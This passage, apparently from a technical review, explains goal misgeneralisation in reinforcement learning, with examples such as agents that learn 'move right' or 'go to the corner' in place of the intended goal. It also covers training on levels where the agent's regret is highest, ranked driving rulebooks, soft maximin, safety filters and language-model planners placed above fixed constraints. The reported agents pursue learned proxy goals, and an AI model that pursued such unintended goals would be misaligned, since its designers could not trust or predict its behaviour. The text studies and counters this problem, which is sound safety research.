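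Suppose a policy that always sends the mouse to the corner loses 0.5 points in each episode where the cheese is elsewhere, and a policy that seeks the cheese has a λ 20 higher. If the cheese is elsewhere in 20% of episodes, the difference in G is 0.1, and the cheese-seeking policy takes over after about 1,500 episodes. If it is elsewhere in only 2%, that takes about 20,000 episodes. If the cheese is always in the corner, the difference is zero, and the cheese-seeking policy never takes over, however long training continues.

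Elliott and colleagues observed similar stages when they trained a neural network on a small grid. In the run they illustrate, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was, and only later learned to go straight to it. Estimated complexity rose sharply at each transition. How closely ordinary training follows the idealised learner is still an open question.

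A preference for simple rules therefore helps only if the intended goal is the simplest one that fits the data. "Get the coin" is simple, but "move right" is simpler because the agent doesn't have to recognise a coin. A proxy can also be easier to learn because it provides more frequent feedback. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for.

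Simplicity also depends on the learner. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually mattered more. Both groups trained neural networks on images of mazes with the same algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. A designer can't tell from the words "reach the yellow line" whether the agent will learn to pursue the colour or the shape.

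With an abstract objective, there are probably more simple alternatives that a controller could learn instead. A controller can read the time of day as a single number, but it's hard to infer from sensor readings whether people are comfortable. The Deep Value Benchmark fits this pattern, since the moral value was less obvious than the surface feature. But a general aim may also lead designers to train a controller in more kinds of building, including hospitals, where the clock rule would soon fail. That benefit would come from the varied training, so a controller with a narrow objective would also gain it if trained in the same buildings. These experiments did not compare a simple and an abstract objective in the same training situations, so they don't show which is easier to learn.

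### Predicting or reading the learned goal

Brown and Young also asked whether designers can predict which goal an agent will learn. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some in one stage and others in two stages with different targets. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and scored each object based on the agent's choices. For about 90% of the pairs left out of the scoring, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' unintended preferences were therefore mostly consistent, although training had not required them to be.

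Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second. When both targets were red, the agent valued red more and learned less about the new shape. Retraining a clock-following heating controller in less regular offices might similarly leave it partly dependent on the clock.

Brown and Young could partly predict these effects from an agent's training history, using a model with ten variables per agent. When fitted to agents trained in one stage, the model also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation. They used one type of network in simple mazes and trained each agent only once.

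A readable policy can reveal the problem more directly, as it did with the Pong agents that followed their opponent's paddle. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent with a decision tree as its policy, trained on a grid where the goal and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, although an agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing any goal.

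*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that planning agents can reduce goal misgeneralisation by learning to reject targets they cannot reach. This wouldn't help in CoinRun, where the agent can reach the right-hand end of the level.

### Training where the policy falls furthest short

Adding the right situations to training is difficult if the designer doesn't know which wrong goal the agent might learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests a way to find them automatically. An adversary, a second part of the training program, searches for levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the policy then trains on those levels. If the mouse heads for the corner and ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese far from the corner have high regret. The adversary therefore selects more of them, even if the designer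 hasn't identified the corner as the mouse's goal.

The paper uses a proof to explain why this should work. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the policy's average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, which is within the limit. That policy may lose 0.8 per level in deployment if the cheese is never in the corner. Minimax training applies the same limit to the worst mix of levels the adversary can choose, so a policy that meets it loses at most 0.02 on average under any mix of the available levels. This guarantee assumes a perfect adversary and a policy that can observe the whole level.

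The adversary seeks high regret rather than low reward because some levels are impossible. If walls surround the cheese, every policy scores zero, and an adversary that seeks low reward might choose such levels forever. Their regret is also zero, so an adversary that seeks high regret avoids them.

In the maze with the cheese usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The best version could also edit levels, and it calculated regret exactly by solving each maze. It worked in all three test environments even when only one level in 100,000 separated the true goal from the proxy.

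Exact regret is rarely available outside such simple environments. A more practical estimate subtracts the policy's current average reward on a level from the highest reward it has ever achieved there. In the task with keys and chests, the agent seldom achieved a high reward on the informative levels by chance, so the estimate could miss how much better the agent could have done. The level-editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training on this task.

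The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual situations the adversary finds. An adversary searching through simulated office schedules could find days when everyone works from home, and training on those days could correct a policy that follows the clock. But if the objective still relied on the motion sensor, the method would not help the engineer asleep in the rest room. Turning off the heating would produce no regret under that objective, so the adversary would not select that night.

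## How can narrow and general objectives be combined?

Engineers don't have to choose between one general objective and a set of specific rules, because a controller can use both for different purposes. Four designs are common:

| Design | General part | Narrow part |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained optimisation | A broad aim, such as using little energy | Limits that the aim cannot override |
| Ranked objectives | Top-ranked aims, such as not harming people | Specific rules further down |
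| Safety filter | Whatever aim a learned controller pursues | Limits on its individual actions |
| Layered control | A principle that a high-level system interprets | Targets that a low-level controller follows |

### A broad aim under hard limits

An office heater that should use as little energy as possible also needs a limit, such as a minimum of 16 °C. In reinforcement learning, the standard form of this design is the constrained Markov decision process. As *CSPO* (2026) defines it, each cost cᵢ has a limit dᵢ, and the problem is to

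maximise J(π) subject to J_cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, and J_cᵢ(π) is its expected total for cost i. In a similar physical example, Kordos and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with an energy penalty and separate limits on torque and tilt.

These limits apply to averages. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, a policy is feasible if its expected cumulative cost stays within the limit. Suppose the cost counts degree-hours below 16 °C and the limit is 1 per night. A policy that keeps the office warm on nine nights and accumulates 10 degree-hours on the tenth meets the limit, even though an engineer sleeping there on the tenth night would be cold.

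Designers can instead apply the constraints at every step. *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which generates graphs rather than controlling a machine, allows an action only if the next state satisfies every constraint. For a moving vehicle, checking one step ahead is not enough. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that are safe now from states in which the policy will also remain safe. For example, a car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop, so if a wall is 30 m ahead, the car is safe now but cannot stop in time. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem with traffic rules, in which a car passing a long truck obeys every rule within its planning horizon but cannot get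 back into its lane before a no-overtaking sign.

Ruling out constraint violations altogether also takes more data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that the number of training episodes its algorithm needs grows as SAH³/ε² if small violations are acceptable, and as SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if none are. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode, ε is the permitted error, and ζ measures how much room the constraints leave. Halving ζ quadruples the number of episodes needed for zero violations.

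Sometimes no action satisfies every constraint. Suppose the office has a 4 kW heater and the temperature outdoors is −15 °C on the coldest night of the year. Holding 16 °C would take 0.15 × 31 = 4.65 kW, so a model predictive controller with a strict limit finds no valid plan. Engineers usually relax the limit to T ≥ 16 − s, where s is a slack variable, and add a penalty for s to the objective. With a large enough penalty, the controller runs the heater at full power and the office settles at about 11.7 °C.

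The form of the penalty also matters on ordinary nights. When it is 1 °C outdoors and each kWh of energy is penalised by 4 points, letting the office cool by one degree saves 0.6 points an hour. A penalty of ρs keeps the office at exactly 16 °C whenever ρ is above 0.6. A penalty of ρs² lets it cool by 0.3/ρ degrees, because very small violations are barely penalised, and no finite ρ eliminates the violation. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, prove a general version of this result for convex problems.

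### Which rule gives way?

With several limits, the designer must also decide which one the controller should break first. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance, and a rulebook ranks the rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When the ranking orders every pair of rules, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule and uses each lower rule only to break ties. No situation counts as infeasible under a rulebook, because the car has to do something even when every outcome is bad.

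Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s when a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead. A solid line separates the car from an empty oncoming lane. If it brakes at 8 m/s² and stays in its lane, it hits the pedestrian at √(15² − 2 × 8 × 12), or about 5.7 m/s. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring harm as the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. If the impact accelerates a 75 kg pedestrian to the car's speed, that is about 1,200 joules:

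| Rule, most important first | Brake in lane | Steer across the line |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | 1,200 J | 0 J |
| Time across a solid line | 0 s | 1.5 s |

The car should cross the line, even if this took ten seconds, because the ranking defines no conversion between joules and seconds.

Another way to permit the manoeuvre is to write exceptions. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system in which the rule against crossing a solid line has an exception for passing a stalled vehicle with caution. This exception would not apply to a pedestrian. The ranking covers both cases, and others that nobody listed, as long as the harm rule can measure them. This is a strong argument for putting a general rule above the specific ones.

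The order of the rules also settles moral questions. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false input that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, too close to avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, it planned to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this left more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it planned to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices alone, and that regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. Their cars used about 15 rules, but the researchers estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen or so ranked groups.

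A strict ranking can also be too strict. If sensor noise makes the predicted harm 0.1 joules on one route and zero on another, the car will take the second route however long or illegal it is. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, sort each violation into discrete levels and combine the levels into a single number. With three rules and 16 levels each, the number could be

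256a + 16b + c

where a is the level for the most important rule. The other two terms never add up to more than 255, so one level of a always outweighs them. Differences smaller than a level count as ties, which prevents some absurd detours, but someone has to choose the levels.

This method is mainly meant to save computation. Solving a ranking exactly means minimising violations of the top rule, then of the next rule among the plans that remain, and so on, before optimising performance. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead starts by requiring every rule and drops groups of rules, least important first, until a solution exists. With a dozen groups, it may have to try up to 2¹² = 4,096 combinations.

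Many engineers therefore use a weighted sum with much larger weights for the more important rules. Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated which weights reproduce the exact ranking in simulated driving. A common choice for safety, law and comfort is 100:10:1, but in nine of the eleven scenario types they calibrated, the calculated weights were nearly equal. The size of the weights relative to the performance term mattered more. Where the data constrained the comfort weight, it had to be at least about 89, while the common method gave it 10. No single set of weights stayed valid throughout a drive, and the typical set was valid for only one time step.

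Most of the same researchers accept an approximate ranking in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). Their controller penalises squared slack with weights of 10⁸ for safety, 10⁵ for traffic law, 10² for comfort and 1 for efficiency. In 150 simulated scenarios, it complied with safety, traffic and similar rules 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the recorded human driving. Making all four weights equal lowered compliance by about 0.9 percentage points. These averages include larger losses on some rules, such as 2.3 points on speed limits. Even collision avoidance was a soft constraint, and the controller relaxed it on 2.5% of steps, though entering a 3 m safety buffer is usually enough to count as relaxing it.

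### Protecting the worst-served objective

A maximin rule judges each plan only by its worst score, so a gain on one objective cannot make up for a loss on another. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tried several compromises between this rule and a plain sum. The most successful one transforms each score x before adding up the results:

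f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

Gains therefore count for less and less as they grow, and losses for more and more. Suppose a robot has three plans, each with a score for speed and one for safety:

| Plan | Speed, safety | Sum | Maximin | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and careless | 5, −2 | 3 | −2 | −4.6 |
| Fast and slightly careless | 5, −0.1 | 4.9 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
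| Slow and careful | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

The sum rates the careless plan above the careful one, and maximin loses all the extra speed to avoid a tiny safety loss. Soft maximin allows the tiny loss but not the large one.

Smith and colleagues tested this on four small grid tasks, each with a performance objective and a safety objective. They compared it with a plain sum and with a ranked method that first brings safety up to a set threshold. The average scores during training were:

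| Task | Sum | Ranking with threshold | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry bottles that break if dropped | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| Carry unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| Go through doors and close them | −0.47 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Move a box without trapping it | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 |

Soft maximin did best on two tasks and failed badly on the box task. After training, the best of the new functions and the ranked method performed about equally, so soft maximin's advantage was mainly that it made fewer mistakes while learning. It was also sensitive to units. Multiplying the safety scores for the breakable bottles by 100 lowered soft maximin's result to −3.49 and raised the plain sum's to 6.05. The designer still has to choose a scale for each objective, as with signal temporal logic scores.

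Smith and colleagues also warn of "decision paralysis". With enough objectives, every action may score badly on at least one, and doing nothing then looks best. They suggest that the machine should then ask a person for help. This could work for an office heater, but not for a car when a pedestrian steps out, because there is no time to wait for an answer.

### Filters around a learned controller

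A safety filter leaves the learned controller's objective unchanged and corrects its actions when they come too close to a limit. One common type uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. At each step, the filter chooses the action closest to the controller's proposal that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

Suppose h is a robot arm's distance from a forbidden region and α is 1 per second. The arm may approach at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away, but at only 0.1 m/s when it is 0.1 m away. If the controller commands 0.2 m/s, the filter changes nothing until the arm is within 0.2 m. The filter keeps the arm in the safe region if the arm starts there, the model of its movement is accurate, and some available action satisfies the condition.

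Most filters define the forbidden region by geometry alone. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added common-sense limits. A language model receives the names of the object in the robot's grip and the objects around it, and lists unsafe combinations. For a cup of water near a laptop, the resulting limits keep the cup out of the space above the laptop, make the robot approach the laptop cautiously and restrict the cup's rotation. A dry sponge may pass over the laptop. The researchers demonstrated the filter on a real arm with a human operator and with learned policies.

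Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, let people give a mobile robot safety instructions while it is running. A language model turns each instruction into a template with an object, a buffer distance and maximum speeds. "Be quiet around the bed" contains no numbers, so the model has to supply them. The filter then simulates many possible movements and calculates

V = maximum over action sequences of the smallest safety margin along the way

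If the filter predicts that the controller's command will leave enough safety margin, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot switches to the safest sequence of movements the filter has found. In simulation and on a real robot, this method enforced instructions that a purely geometric filter missed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot formally guarantee continued safety, because it checks a limited number of movements over a short horizon. They consider this acceptable for a robot that can stop within a few steps, but the same argument would not apply to a fast car.

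*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) uses a vision-language model to adjust how cautious the filter is. With the obstacle's geometry held fixed, the robot left 0.405 m more space around a person than around a harmless object, while filters without visual information treated both alike. The model took 0.158 seconds on average to respond and the control loop ran every 0.0167 seconds, so about nine control steps passed before each response. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s moves 0.24 m in that time. The filter keeps running meanwhile, but its level of caution may be out of date.

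Engineers can also add filters to vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier filters of this kind for geometric and common-sense limits.

The certificate covers only the limits that the filter receives. If the language model fails to list the laptop, the filter will let the cup pass over it. Brunke and colleagues' system gives each object the closest label from a fixed list, so it could mistake an unfamiliar electronic device for a book. A filter also doesn't correct the controller's goal, so a robot may open the wrong drawer while respecting every limit.

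### An interpreter above a controller

In a layered design, a high-level system interprets the principle and a low-level controller carries out the result. For the office, a language model could read "keep occupants comfortable without waste", the calendar and messages from staff, and then set a target temperature for each hour. *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (2025) proposes a similar structure for robots:

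minimise the cost written by the language model, subject to the dynamics and constraints fixed in advance

According to the paper, the robot will not violate these constraints even if the language model hallucinates or someone attacks it. This holds only if the problem is feasible and the model of the robot is accurate. In the office, if the language model wrongly concludes that nobody is there and sets a target of 5 °C, the fixed minimum keeps the temperature at 16 °C. But if it sets 21 °C for an empty building, the controller will waste energy without violating any constraint.

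The high-level system may also set a target that the controller cannot reach. Suppose the office is at 16 °C at six in the morning and the language model sets a target of 21 °C by eight. If the building stores 1.5 kWh of heat per degree and it is 1 °C outdoors, a 4 kW heater can bring it to only about 18.1 °C. In *Contract-based hierarchical control using predictive feasibility value functions* (2025), the upper layer uses the lower controller's slack to assess whether a target is feasible. Here the slack would be the 2.9 °C shortfall, so heating would have to start earlier, at about half past two. The upper layer doesn't need to know the building's heat loss, but the paper proposes estimating the penalty for slack with a function such as a neural network, and this estimate can be wrong. Checking feasibility also doesn't show whether the language model interpreted the principle correctly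 when it set the target.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, compares designs by how directly the language model influences the machine. The guarantees become weaker as its influence becomes more direct, but none of them covers the interpretation:

| What the language model does | Guarantees that survive | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts an existing controller's settings | The controller's own, if engineers limit the adjustments | Whether the settings suit the situation |
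| Breaks a goal into skills or targets | The low-level controller's own | Whether the targets serve the goal |
| Produces the actions itself | No formal guarantees | Both the interpretation and the movement |

A second model could check each target against a robot constitution, but it would have to interpret that constitution too. Engineers can also limit the harm from a mistake by restricting the targets, for example to 16–22 °C. A wrong target within that range wastes at most 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 kW or leaves people about five degrees too cold. But to choose the range, the engineers have to decide in advance what "comfortable" and "without waste" could reasonably require.
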